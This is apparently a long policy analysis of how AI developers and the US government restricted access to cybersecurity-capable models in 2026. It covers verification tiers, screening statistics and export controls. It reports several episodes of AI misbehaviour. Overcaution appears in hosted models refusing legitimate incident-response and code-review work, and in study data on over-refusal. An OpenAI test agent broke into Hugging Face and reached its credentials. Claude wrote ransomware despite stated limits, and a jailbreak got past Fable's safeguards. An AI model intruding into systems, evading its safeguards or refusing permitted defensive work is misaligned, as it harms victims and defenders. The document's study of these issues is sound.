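Both companies restrict individuals to the lowest tier, but Anthropic's lowest tier includes its Mythos models, while OpenAI gives its specialised models only to organisations, with rare exceptions. In April Anthropic had been much more restrictive than OpenAI, but by late 2026 a verified individual with a paid account could use Anthropic's most capable cybersecurity model for defensive work.

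Anthropic also allows some work for outside customers, if it has approved the service separately. For example, a security firm's staff can run the model on a client's code and give the client a finished report, as long as the client never uses the model directly. OpenAI bans all customer use under Trusted Access and refers such firms to a separate partner programme.

Anthropic requires members to let it store their requests and the model's answers to look for misuse, though organisations with an existing exemption can keep it. It normally stores Mythos data for 30 days. OpenAI does not automatically exempt approved customers from data storage, but it can agree to do so separately. Customers with such an agreement need an additional safety system to use GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's most restricted model.

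Anthropic prohibits some uses in every tier, including extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data and attacks that knock a service offline. It can narrow or withdraw a member's access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Unlike Meta with LLaMA, Anthropic can enforce these decisions immediately, because the model runs on computers that it or its cloud partners control.

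### Anthropic's five reasons for refusal

In October Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page listed reasons the company might turn an organisation down. They concerned the nature of the applicant's work, whether Anthropic could verify the applicant, the environment where the applicant operated, its customers and the tier it wanted. This is the fullest account of who should be denied access that any developer discussed here has published. By early December the list was no longer on the page.

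Anthropic built the programme for defence, and organisations whose main business falls outside that purpose may be ineligible. Judging applicants by their work is fair because they choose it, and this rule would exclude a company that openly sells spyware or exploits to anyone who pays. But an organisation's main business is a poor measure of risk. A hospital's main business is medicine, and a company that carries out test attacks spends most of its time breaking into systems, yet Anthropic welcomes both kinds of applicant. Whether the systems' owners have agreed to the work matters more. A criminal group would also describe itself as a testing company, so the rule works only if Anthropic can check the description.

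Anthropic has to confirm who an organisation is and what it does. For the Red Team tier, a small testing firm without a recognised accreditation or similar proof must show that it registered as a business at least a year ago. It also needs two testers with professional certificates, public information about its services, and a recent report, contract or client reference. These requirements would stop someone who set up a fake company last week, but not patient attackers with a real company or a dishonest employee of a respectable one. They also exclude an honest six-month-old start-up. They are still reasonable for the riskier tiers, because Anthropic cannot assess intentions directly and a record of past work is at least some evidence.

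Early checks were much lighter. Helton, a security practitioner, joined the programme in April and described the experience in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (2026). Approval took a few days and covered work with both defensive and offensive uses, but not writing ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Claude wrote ransomware for Helton anyway. This was one user's experience with an older model, before Anthropic introduced the tiers, but it shows that verifying a user does not ensure that limits on use work.

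The third reason is the environment where an organisation operates. Anthropic considers local law and the risk that someone could divert the model to other uses or compel the organisation to provide access. This could stop a government from using a local company to reach a model it could not get directly. A company that must obey a government order to provide access cannot credibly promise to refuse, however honest its staff are. But of the five reasons, this is the least fair to applicants, who cannot change their country's laws. A hospital could lose access because of its government's conduct. Anthropic did not name any countries or laws, so applicants could not predict the outcome. A state could also get around the restriction by working through a company in a country that Anthropic trusts.

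Anthropic is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they are more likely to pass the capability on or use it for something else. For example, a contractor that builds hacking tools for a spy agency may tell the truth about its work and have full legal authority, yet still use the model to attack other people's systems. However, armed forces and police also have networks to defend. Anthropic does not ban such applicants, and government red teams, which test their own systems by attacking them, can apply for the Red Team tier. The word "primarily" in Anthropic's explanation leaves a gap, since a company with mostly commercial customers could also serve an intelligence agency.

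Finally, an organisation may fail to qualify for the tier it applied for but still get a lower one. Higher tiers have stricter requirements, which is fair because they allow more dangerous work. Seat limits, background checks on staff and restrictions on their devices reduce the number of people who could misuse an approved account.

The top tier is harder to defend as fair. The US government helps review every new applicant, including foreign ones, and Anthropic has not published the criteria for that review. Members of Project Glasswing moved into this tier without new approval for current models. Anthropic had already imposed security requirements on at least the later members, but a company it invited in the spring could still skip a review that an equally qualified competitor had to pass in the autumn.

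Refused applicants can apply again after seven days, and Anthropic recommends this if they have stronger evidence. Better documents could solve a verification problem, but they would not help an organisation that Anthropic refused because of its country or customers.

### What a good screen does to honest applicants

Even an accurate screen can refuse more honest people than malicious ones. Suppose 10,000 people apply, 1% of them malicious, and the screen refuses 90% of the malicious applicants and 5% of the honest ones. It would refuse 90 malicious people and 495 honest ones.

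| | Malicious | Honest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Applicants | 100 | 9,900 |
| Refused | 90 | 495 |
| Admitted | 10 | 9,405 |

The company has refused 585 people, and only about 15% of them are malicious. In general, if *b* is the share of applicants who are malicious, *d* the share of those whom the screen stops, and *f* the share of honest applicants it wrongly refuses, then:

malicious share of refusals = (*b* × *d*) / (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

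The result depends heavily on how rare malicious applicants are. If they make up 0.1% of applicants instead of 1%, the same screen refuses about 55 honest people for every malicious one it stops.

The screen is still useful because it reduces the malicious share from one in 100 applicants to about one in 940 admitted users. But it also turns away 5.5 honest applicants for each malicious one, so it is worthwhile only if stopping one abuser prevents more harm than refusing 5.5 defenders causes. That is likely if the abuser would have shut down a hospital and the defenders have other good tools. It is less likely if the abuser can download a similar model, because refusing access then prevents much less harm.

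Letting people reapply also changes the numbers. If each attempt were independent and had the same odds, three attempts would let in 27 of the 100 malicious applicants instead of 10, but only about one honest applicant would fail all three times. Real attempts are not independent, because someone without a passport will fail for the same reason each time and a fraudster may learn from each refusal.

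These numbers are invented, and neither company's published rules include real ones. A hosted service can also screen users less strictly than a developer that releases weights, because it can still catch some of the ten malicious users after admitting them.

### Complaints about the screening

OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin told reporters in April that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity. The complaint fits Project Glasswing well, because CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks sell security products and got to use Mythos while their smaller competitors had to wait. But Anthropic also invited Google, which develops competing AI models, so it was not simply favouring friendly companies.

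Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body of private and public organisations might eventually be the best home for this work. It then expanded the project and opened applications, but it still decides most cases itself. OpenAI relies on fixed checks that apply to everyone, which protects applicants from favouritism but offers little help to someone wrongly refused. Its support staff cannot override a failed verification or explain the checks behind it. When a technical error in its verification process caused some individual Daybreak Blue users to lose access, OpenAI apologised and told them to apply again, without guaranteeing that they would get their access back.

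Privacy is another concern, because security work involves clients' confidential code and unrepaired flaws. LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) described specialists in the October programme as accepting closer surveillance in return for access without the usual filters. Their stored requests could attract attackers. Anthropic says it logs every time a person views the data, deletes the data after 30 days in almost all cases and does not train models on it. It also plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control. The companies still need some record to catch attackers who spread a harmful project over many requests. Letting customers control the storage is a good compromise if automatic monitoring works as well there.

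The identity checks create a separate collection of sensitive data. According to Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* page, an outside company, Persona, holds the images of users' documents and faces. Anthropic can view them when it needs to, for example to review an appeal, and promises to use them only to confirm identity and meet its legal and safety obligations.

Some people cannot pass these checks. Anthropic requires an original government photo ID and rejects copies, digital IDs, student cards and temporary paper documents. A refugee with temporary papers, or someone whose only valid licence is on a phone, would fail however good their work is. Anthropic accepts documents from most countries, allows several attempts and offers a help form to people who still fail. OpenAI rejects anyone under 18, including talented 17-year-olds who report flaws for rewards, and does not offer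 Daybreak in every region. Neither company's published rules include an alternative, such as letting a well-known open-source project vouch for a contributor. Vouching would be easier to abuse than a passport check, but might be acceptable for the lowest tier.

Small organisations may lack the staff, certificates or money to qualify. Anthropic mainly addresses this by giving them the model's results without direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the greatest risk comes from users who can steer the model themselves. A scanning tool that returns only a list of flaws and suggested repairs is much harder to misuse. In August the company began offering such scans to business customers and promised $35 million in credits for open-source security. In October, Anthropic (2026) added free regular scans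 for open-source projects and a programme that sends engineers to help operators of critical infrastructure. OpenAI said in April that its free scanning had reached more than 1,000 open-source projects.

This is probably the best of the companies' replies, because a volunteer who maintains a small program may need a repair more than a powerful model. But it works only for tasks the provider has anticipated. Anthropic admitted in October that its partners had found many flaws but had not yet reduced the overall risk enough. A scan also does little for a team responding to a break-in, which needs to ask its own questions about the attacker's tools. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from leading models, a problem Hugging Face's incident responders had run into in July.

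## Hugging Face in July 2026: a defender refused by hosted models

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. To find out what the agent had done, the company's security staff asked hosted AI models to analyse the attack records, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese developer Z.AI had released a month earlier.

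### The blocked requests

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by the company's services. Hugging Face found no sign of tampering with the models it hosts for the public. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the intruder was a set of its own models that it had been testing.

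The staff needed to use a log of more than 17,000 events to reconstruct the timeline of the intrusion, identify which credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoys. They first sent the material to leading models through commercial APIs. Because the log was full of real attack commands and exploit code, the safeguards treated the requests as dangerous. Hugging Face did not name the providers or say how many requests they had blocked.

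Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The company said that analysing the log with AI agents took hours instead of the usual days. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a later, more detailed account, in which Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions and said that open-weight models, particularly GLM-5.2, had helped it decipher most of the code the intruder had encrypted. Running the model locally also kept the log, and the credentials in it, from reaching an outside company, which would have been an advantage even if the hosted models had answered.

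Hugging Face advised other defenders to prepare for an attack by choosing and checking a capable model that they can run themselves. One of its employees later published a practical guide, *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026). The advice is easier to follow for a company with a lot of computing hardware, and a reader of the disclosure asked whether a much smaller model would be good enough for everybody else.

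The company added that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and that it was passing its feedback to the providers.

### Why a filter stops defenders

A filter that checks only the text of a request cannot tell a responder from an attacker, because someone investigating a break-in may submit the same log of attack commands as someone hoping to reuse them.

Asking users to explain themselves does not solve this. The Reuters reporters Soni and Singh noted that attackers in recent break-ins tricked models into helping by making the work look like legitimate defence. AI companies have been wary of relaxing their safeguards since.

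Providers also block some harmless requests on purpose. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published two weeks before the disclosure, explained that the model's classifiers block clearly harmful requests, ambiguous ones such as a search for software flaws, and a "safety margin" of requests that are probably benign. Because of this margin, a user who finds a small gap in the filter usually reaches only harmless requests. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. It expected this to frustrate users but accepted that so it could offer the model's other abilities widely. Anthropic may not have been one of the providers that Hugging Face tried, but its explanation suggests that a filter can be working as designed when it blocks a defender's request.

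Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Coursera, described a similar refusal in *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*. His team had asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to check its own program, OpenWorker, for security flaws. One stopped partway through, and the other tried to hand the job to a weaker model. The team finished the review with GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Ng saw no security benefit in refusing to help people find flaws in their own code. But OpenWorker is open source, so an attacker targeting its users could have submitted the same code with the same request.

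Neither case shows how often models refuse defenders. The best measurements come from *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), which examined 2,390 legitimate requests from an American competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o refused 10.2% and the open-weight Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%. The refusal rate was 18.9% for requests about responding to an attack, 34.3% for analysing malicious software and 43.8% for making a system harder to break into.

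The models refused none of the students' requests to analyse logs. Hugging Face was refused help with the same task, perhaps because its logs contained more attack code. Requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload" failed 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.2% for other requests.

The models refused 21.8% of student requests that claimed permission and 11.6% of those that did not. The two groups of requests might have differed in other ways, so Campbell and colleagues removed the claims from the first group and resubmitted the requests. The refusal rate fell to 13.7%, which suggests that the claims themselves caused most of the difference. The models may have learned to associate such claims with attempts to trick them.

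These figures probably don't describe the hosted models of 2026, which have separate classifiers as well as trained refusals. The study also counted vague, general advice as a refusal, so some students got an unhelpful answer rather than an outright refusal.

A provider could reduce the problem without knowing who is asking. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes judging a request by how much it would contribute to an attack, how risky that attack would be, how much the answer would help defence, how often legitimate users make such requests, and how technically complex the task is. By that standard, a provider might let anyone request a timeline from the log of a past attack, but refuse to improve the exploit code in that log. Deciphering hidden code is a harder case, because the result could help another attacker.

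Otherwise the provider needs information from outside the request, which the verification programmes at OpenAI and Anthropic collect. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme after the attack. A company can't wait days for approval during a break-in, so verification helps only those who applied beforehand.

### The argument for open weights

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, drew a stronger conclusion than the company's disclosure did. "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission," he said in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026). He also wrote on X that all defenders need more powerful models "without restrictions", which is hard to reconcile with the statement that the incident was no argument against safeguards.

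Others agreed with him. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models would do anyway. Ng pointed out in *When guardrails go wrong* that closed-model companies had presented their own guarded models as protection against the danger of open ones, but this time a closed model had carried out the attack and an open model had helped the defence.

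*What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026) applies the case to proposals to ban Chinese models in the United States. Hugging Face could not have used GLM-5.2 under such a ban. Sherman is right that a ban would have a drawback that nobody notices until an emergency, but he goes too far in suggesting that it would have kept the company from defending its networks. The staff could have read the log themselves, though much more slowly, or tried American open-weight models such as OpenAI's gpt-oss. Nobody has reported whether those models would have been good enough.

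In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, the blogger Scott Alexander accepted that the refusals had happened but objected to how people were telling the story. He pointed out that GLM-5.2 had only analysed the attack afterwards and had not stopped the intruder. It explained some technical details but failed to identify the culprit, which became known only when OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible. Alexander also noted that Delangue had shared posts crediting the Chinese model with a "heroic stand".

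Several accounts exaggerated GLM-5.2's part. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026) did so in its headline, and Forlini wrote that Hugging Face had used GLM-5.2 to detect the attack. The economist Tyler Cowen suggested in Marginal Revolution's *The optimal Bayesian update?* (2026) that people might worry less because "the inferior Chinese cyber-defense seems to have performed just fine". Hugging Face said that the alarm came from a different system, which uses language models to sort security alerts. It did not name those models, so it is unclear whether an open-weight model helped detect the attack.

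*Benchmark Contamination* (2026), citing a later investigation, reports that the attack ended on 13 July because Hugging Face cut off access. OpenAI also said that Hugging Face had stopped the activity. Alexander's account therefore also needs correcting where he wrote that the intruder got everything it wanted and then left. Hugging Face's defenders deserve more credit than he gave them, but this does not contradict his point about GLM-5.2.

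Alexander also drew attention to Hugging Face's interests. The company hosts open-weight models, so it benefits when they look like a security tool. After the incident, Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to develop open security technology, which Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* called mostly a lobbying effort. Closed-model companies just as obviously benefit from the opposite conclusion. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) accused all sides of opportunism, including academics like himself, whose research depends on open models. He also argued in favour of closed models that somebody is liable when one of them breaks into a company. Hugging Face could turn to OpenAI, but it might have had nobody to turn to if a stranger had used a downloaded model.

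The incident is also weak evidence about how well safeguards restrain attackers. Hugging Face complained that usage policies bound its own staff but not its attacker. This was true, but OpenAI had switched off the filters to test its own models, which an ordinary customer cannot do. The case therefore doesn't show whether a criminal could have got the same help from a hosted model or would have needed an open-weight one.

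The case does show that the refusals hindered a legitimate user. Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, told Soni and Singh that restricting defenders while attackers have capable models creates "an asymmetric disadvantage". Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, replied in effect that the remedy was to control who gets which capability rather than remove the safeguards. Both could be right, and the disagreement depends on whom a restriction delays and by how much.

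### Commey's model of who waits

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, July 2026, revised October 2026) models this question mathematically. In the model, a developer with a powerful dual-use system must decide whether to release its weights. Keeping them private delays people only until they build, steal or download a comparable model.

Three groups of outsiders matter. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state hackers, look for substitutes and can strip the safeguards from any model they download. Distributed defenders, such as hospitals and volunteer programmers, also look for substitutes. Opportunistic abusers mostly use whatever is easy to get. The developer can also choose a smaller group of defenders to receive the model early.

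Commey assumes that each of the first two groups finds substitutes at a constant yearly rate. If the rate is λ, the chance of still lacking one after *t* years is:

share without a substitute = e^(−λ*t*)

His starting rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 a year for defenders, so the average wait (one divided by the rate) is a little under 13 months for adversaries and about 17 months for defenders.

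| Time without a release | Adversaries without a substitute | Defenders without a substitute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Six months | 62% | 70% |
| One year | 39% | 50% |
| Two years | 15% | 25% |

After a year, half of the defenders are still waiting, but only 39% of the adversaries are. Commey assumes that controlled access keeps out almost all opportunistic abusers, leaving only 4% of the misuse they would cause if the weights were public with few restrictions.

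The gap between the first two groups leads to the paper's main result. Restriction gives sophisticated adversaries an advantage in access exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do. To compare the groups over the whole future, Commey gives later years less weight, using a discount rate *r* of 0.35. Adding up the chance of having a substitute at every moment, with these weights, gives:

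discounted share of time with a substitute = λ / (λ + *r*)

This is about 73% for adversaries and 67% for defenders. The fraction always rises with λ, so the restriction favours whichever group is faster, which here is the adversaries.

An immediate release gives everyone the model at once, so it adds more to the group with more people still waiting, which at these rates is the defenders. This holds only if the model is equally useful to both sides. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders, but the model is five times as useful for attack as for defence. After a year, release has added 0.68 units of capability to the adversaries and 0.61 to the defenders, even though far more of the defenders were waiting.

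The result about access does not show that release is better, because a release also lets in the opportunistic abusers, and the developer can't reverse it if something goes badly wrong. To weigh these effects, Commey gives each of four policies a single score, its benefits minus its harms. All the scores below are negative, so the one closest to zero is best.

| Policy | Who gets the model | Opportunistic misuse that remains | Score |
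| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Controlled access | Only users the developer admits | 4% | −1.459 |
| Defender-first window | Chosen defenders, then everyone | 4% at first, then 38% | −1.067 |
| Open weights with safeguards | Everyone at once | 38% | −1.112 |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | Everyone at once | 100% | −1.955 |

Commey assumes that safeguards an expert can remove still deter 62% of opportunistic misuse, so they make a large difference in the model. They also slow down legitimate users, as happened to Hugging Face. In the model, such safeguards are worthwhile when the misuse they prevent outweighs the loss of defensive and other benefits.

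The defender-first window wins only narrowly, and any of the four policies can win with other values. Controlled access does best when opportunistic misuse is severe and sophisticated adversaries are slow to find substitutes. Open weights with minimal restrictions do best when there is very little misuse for safeguards to prevent.

Commey tested 2,048 combinations of values. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of them, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages depend on which values he allowed, so they are not the chances that each policy is right. Controlled access came out best 32.3% of the time when he widened the ranges, almost as often as safeguarded open weights, and 7.7% of the time when he narrowed them.

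### The chance that a head start works

A defender-first window, of which Project Glasswing could be the first stage, is useful only if the chosen defenders put protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. Suppose defenders deploy protection at a yearly rate *m*, adversaries find substitutes at a rate *s*, and the head start lasts *t* years.

The chance that defenders deploy in a very short interval d*x* around time *x* is *m*e^(−*mx*) d*x*. The chance that the adversaries still have no substitute at that time is e^(−*sx*). If the two are independent, multiplying them gives the chance that the defenders succeed at that moment, and adding up all the moments from 0 to *t* gives:

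chance of success = *m* / (*m* + *s*) × (1 − e^(−(*m* + *s*)*t*))

This agrees with Proposition 5 of the paper. The first factor is the chance that defenders would win the race if it had no time limit. The second is the chance that at least one side finishes before the head start ends.

With *m* = 2 (defenders need six months on average), *s* = 0.95 and a head start of half a year, the first factor is 2 / 2.95, or 0.68, and the second is 0.77. The chance of success is their product, about 52%. Commey's starting value of *m* = 2.5 raises that chance to about 60%.

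A longer head start helps less and less. With *m* = 2, a full year gives a 64% chance of success, and a longer one can't raise it above 68%, because in the remaining cases the adversaries find a substitute first. In Commey's example with slow defenders and fast adversaries (*m* = 0.5, *s* = 4), a one-year head start succeeds only 11% of the time, and extending it indefinitely would barely help.

Speeding up defenders can therefore help more than giving them extra time. In the half-year example, doubling *m* from 2 to 4 raises the chance of success from 52% to 74%, while doubling the head start raises it only to 64%. Access alone does not count as deployment in this formula. A flaw that a partner has found but not yet repaired still leaves the software open to attack, so money for repairs may protect more people than another six months of exclusive access.

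### What nobody has measured

Commey chose the rates of 0.95 and 0.70, like all the other values in the model, to illustrate the argument and did not estimate them from data. Nobody knows whether sophisticated adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders do, and if they don't, the main result reverses. Citing the 39% and 50% as empirical findings would be a mistake.

Commey's model also assumes that defenders and sophisticated adversaries find substitutes independently. But one public release can supply both groups on the same day, as GLM-5.2 did in June. How soon each group can use the released model then depends on its hardware and skills. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on at least 64 AI processors, which a state agency could probably obtain more easily than a small hospital could. In a variation of Commey's model, both groups receive the weights at the same time but take different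 amounts of time to start using them. With his starting values, releasing the weights immediately with safeguards is better than the defender-first window only if defenders start using them sooner than sophisticated adversaries do.

Commey suggests two ways to help responders without publishing a model. An operator of critical infrastructure could keep a vetted model on its own machines, or a provider could offer identified responders an emergency mode. In that mode, responders would have permission for only one incident and would work in an isolated environment, while the provider would keep tamper-evident logs and review them afterwards. Either option would have given Hugging Face a model that would read the log, but only the first would also have kept the stolen credentials in-house. However, a private copy could leak, as LLaMA did.

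To choose between such arrangements, providers would need to know how often their safeguards block legitimate security work and how long it takes to get an exception. Commey lists both among the quantities nobody has measured. Hugging Face reported that its requests failed but did not say how many it had sent, whether it had asked for an exception, or how GLM-5.2's analysis compared with what a hosted model would have produced.

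## The US government's restrictions of June 2026: nationality and official approval

Until June 2026, American AI companies mostly chose their own users. That month, the US government barred foreigners from two Anthropic models, then decided which customers could try a new OpenAI model first. Congress had passed no law for this, and the first restriction came ten days after an executive order that disclaimed any mandatory licensing of AI models.

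### The executive order of 2 June

Officials had worried about AI hacking since April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said on a podcast that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had come to Washington and "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon". Sacks thought Amodei had frightened everyone but that the warning was partly true, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

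The resulting order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave agencies 60 days to set up a review of new models. The director of the National Security Agency would use classified tests of hacking ability to decide whether a model was a "covered frontier model". Officials would also work with developers to design a voluntary framework that let a developer ask whether a model still in development qualified, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who would get the model early.

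The order places the 30 days before the developer gives the model to any other trusted partner. Press reports described them as a period before public release, but the public could wait considerably longer. The order set no criteria for choosing partners, but it directed the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Project Glasswing had largely left out these small defenders.

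The order added that nothing in its section on new models authorised "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June and Mythos 5 mostly to vetted organisations, as DW reported. On 12 June it received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring it to obtain an "individually-validated license" before sending either model abroad or providing it to any "foreign person", wherever that person was (News Times, 2026). Anthropic disabled both models for all customers.

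The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called it unprecedented to apply export controls to AI models and to the service of providing access to them.

A jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, triggered the restrictions. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that an Amazon researcher found it and that Amazon's chief executive told officials, who feared that attackers could use it. Lutnick's letter did not explain the concern. Anthropic responded the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It said that officials had described the technique only verbally, and that the technique essentially meant asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. It also said that the model had found a few minor,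 known flaws in the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same.

If that is right, the marginal risk was close to zero. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford who had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research, told reporters that "pretty much nobody" in his industry saw a factual basis for the ban.

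Anthropic also argued that a general standard of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would halt all new releases by leading developers, because no company can yet prevent such jailbreaks completely. The argument is convincing for narrow jailbreaks, but it would not cover a universal one, which testers at the UK's AI Security Institute had made some progress towards. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in statute and "grounded in technical facts".

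### How a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

Under US export rules, a foreign person is, with a few exceptions, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident. The term also covers organisations incorporated outside the United States. The directive applied to foreign persons even inside the country, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because a French student in Boston, for example, would still have had access.

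*How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time. An email address and a payment card are weak evidence of citizenship. A business account may serve thousands of employees, and a company that builds an app on Anthropic's API may not know who its own users are. Even a good check would have left Anthropic in breach. Anthropic said the ban affected a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If 100 million of them were foreign and Anthropic had introduced a check overnight that caught 99%, it would still have served a million foreigners without a licence.

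Switching the models off was the only safe way to comply immediately. Reddie suggests that it may also have served a political purpose, and it certainly meant that a rule aimed at foreigners affected American customers too.

The law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Such controls would burden Americans too, since they would have to prove citizenship or permanent residence to get access.

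### Approved customers

On 26 June Lutnick partly relaxed the ban on Mythos 5 but kept Fable 5 blocked. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), his department had assessed the "diversion risks", meaning the danger that a model ends up with someone other than the approved user. Anthropic could now provide Mythos 5 without a licence to the organisations on an attached list, and to foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic itself.

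The more dangerous model was therefore restored first. Officials could examine a short list of organisations, whereas Fable was meant for everybody. But this gave selected users a model with its safeguards against hacking lifted, while the public went without a model that still had them.

OpenAI had announced its own restriction a few hours earlier. It explained in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request and had told the government of their participation. Chief executive Sam Altman told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer" (quoted in Park, *The Federal Gate*). OpenAI did not name the roughly 20 customers.

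OpenAI's own tests had not indicated that Sol needed this treatment. The model found bugs in the browsers Chromium and Firefox and some building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack without help. OpenAI judged Sol below "Critical", the top level of hacking risk in its safety framework. The company conceded that such tests cannot capture every way people might combine a model with other tools, and gave that uncertainty as one reason for a phased release. It still objected to government selection as a long-term default, because this kept the best tools from cyber defenders and foreign partners, among others. It cooperated because it thought this was the best way to get a wide release within weeks.

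On 30 June Lutnick ended the licence requirement for both Anthropic models, in a letter quoted by Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable returned worldwide the next day with a new classifier that government researchers had tested. Anthropic admitted that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. The government still had a say over who got Mythos 5. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reported that the model was available only to selected US organisations and that Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over readmitting its other partners.

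| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use GPT-5.6 Sol |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9 June | The public | Mostly vetted organisations | Not yet released |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers | Not yet released |
| 26 June | No customers | Organisations on the government's list | About 20 approved customers |
| 1 July | The public | Selected US organisations | Approved customers |
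| 8 July | The public | Selected US organisations | Government clears a broad launch |

### Nationality and ownership as grounds for refusal

Nationality is a rough guide to the risk that a foreign state will use its citizens to gain access to a model. A government can threaten a citizen's relatives or demand cooperation by law, and American prosecutors have less power over people who live abroad. But the reported fear was that anybody who knew the trick could use Fable for hacking. An American criminal who knew it would have been just as dangerous, but the letter did not restrict American users.

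The directive was also much broader than the rule it cited. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the rule covers military intelligence users from a defined set of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. Lutnick applied it to foreigners of every nationality and did not explain how the models could be used for military intelligence.

The restrictions cut off many people who posed no particular threat. A Danish hospital's security team lost access, as did the British government testers who had helped Anthropic look for weaknesses in Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's foreign employees also lost access, although the company may have needed some of them to fix the weakness that had alarmed officials. There is a real risk that an employee will copy a model's weights for a foreign state, but checking passports would not catch an American whom that state had bribed.

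Anthropic was already using a different test, based on ownership. In September 2025 it barred companies, wherever they operate, that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in places where it does not offer its models, such as China. It reasoned that the authorities in such places can compel a company to share data or work with intelligence services, and that companies had been using foreign subsidiaries to get around its regional limits.

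Ownership is a better test than nationality because it shows who can give a company orders. Under Anthropic's ownership rule, a Chinese engineer at a Danish bank keeps access, while the Singapore branch of a Beijing company loses it. The June directive would have barred the engineer for being foreign, and both the branch and the bank for being incorporated abroad. Ownership is also easier to check, because a provider can look at company records once per customer without asking employees for passports.

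The rule still denies access to a Chinese-owned games studio with no interest in hacking, and an investor can avoid it by staying at 49% or holding shares in somebody else's name. It also doesn't cover individuals who work for a state on their own account. It suits selling services to businesses, where the customer is a company with a traceable owner.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

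Export controls normally stop goods, software or technical information from leaving the country. Fable's weights stayed on servers run by Anthropic or its cloud partners, and users abroad only sent questions and received answers. The Harvard Law Review essay casts doubt on whether this is an export.

Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, which lets it tell one company, in confidence, that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction. To reach foreigners inside the United States, it relied on the "deemed export" rule, which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner on American soil as sending it to that person's home country. The ban on those users therefore depended on whether letting someone use a model counts as releasing it.

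In 2016 the Commerce Department's export bureau wrote that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The deemed-export rule also does not cover object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an expert can, with much effort, work out the source code from it. Someone chatting with Fable does not see its weights or its code.

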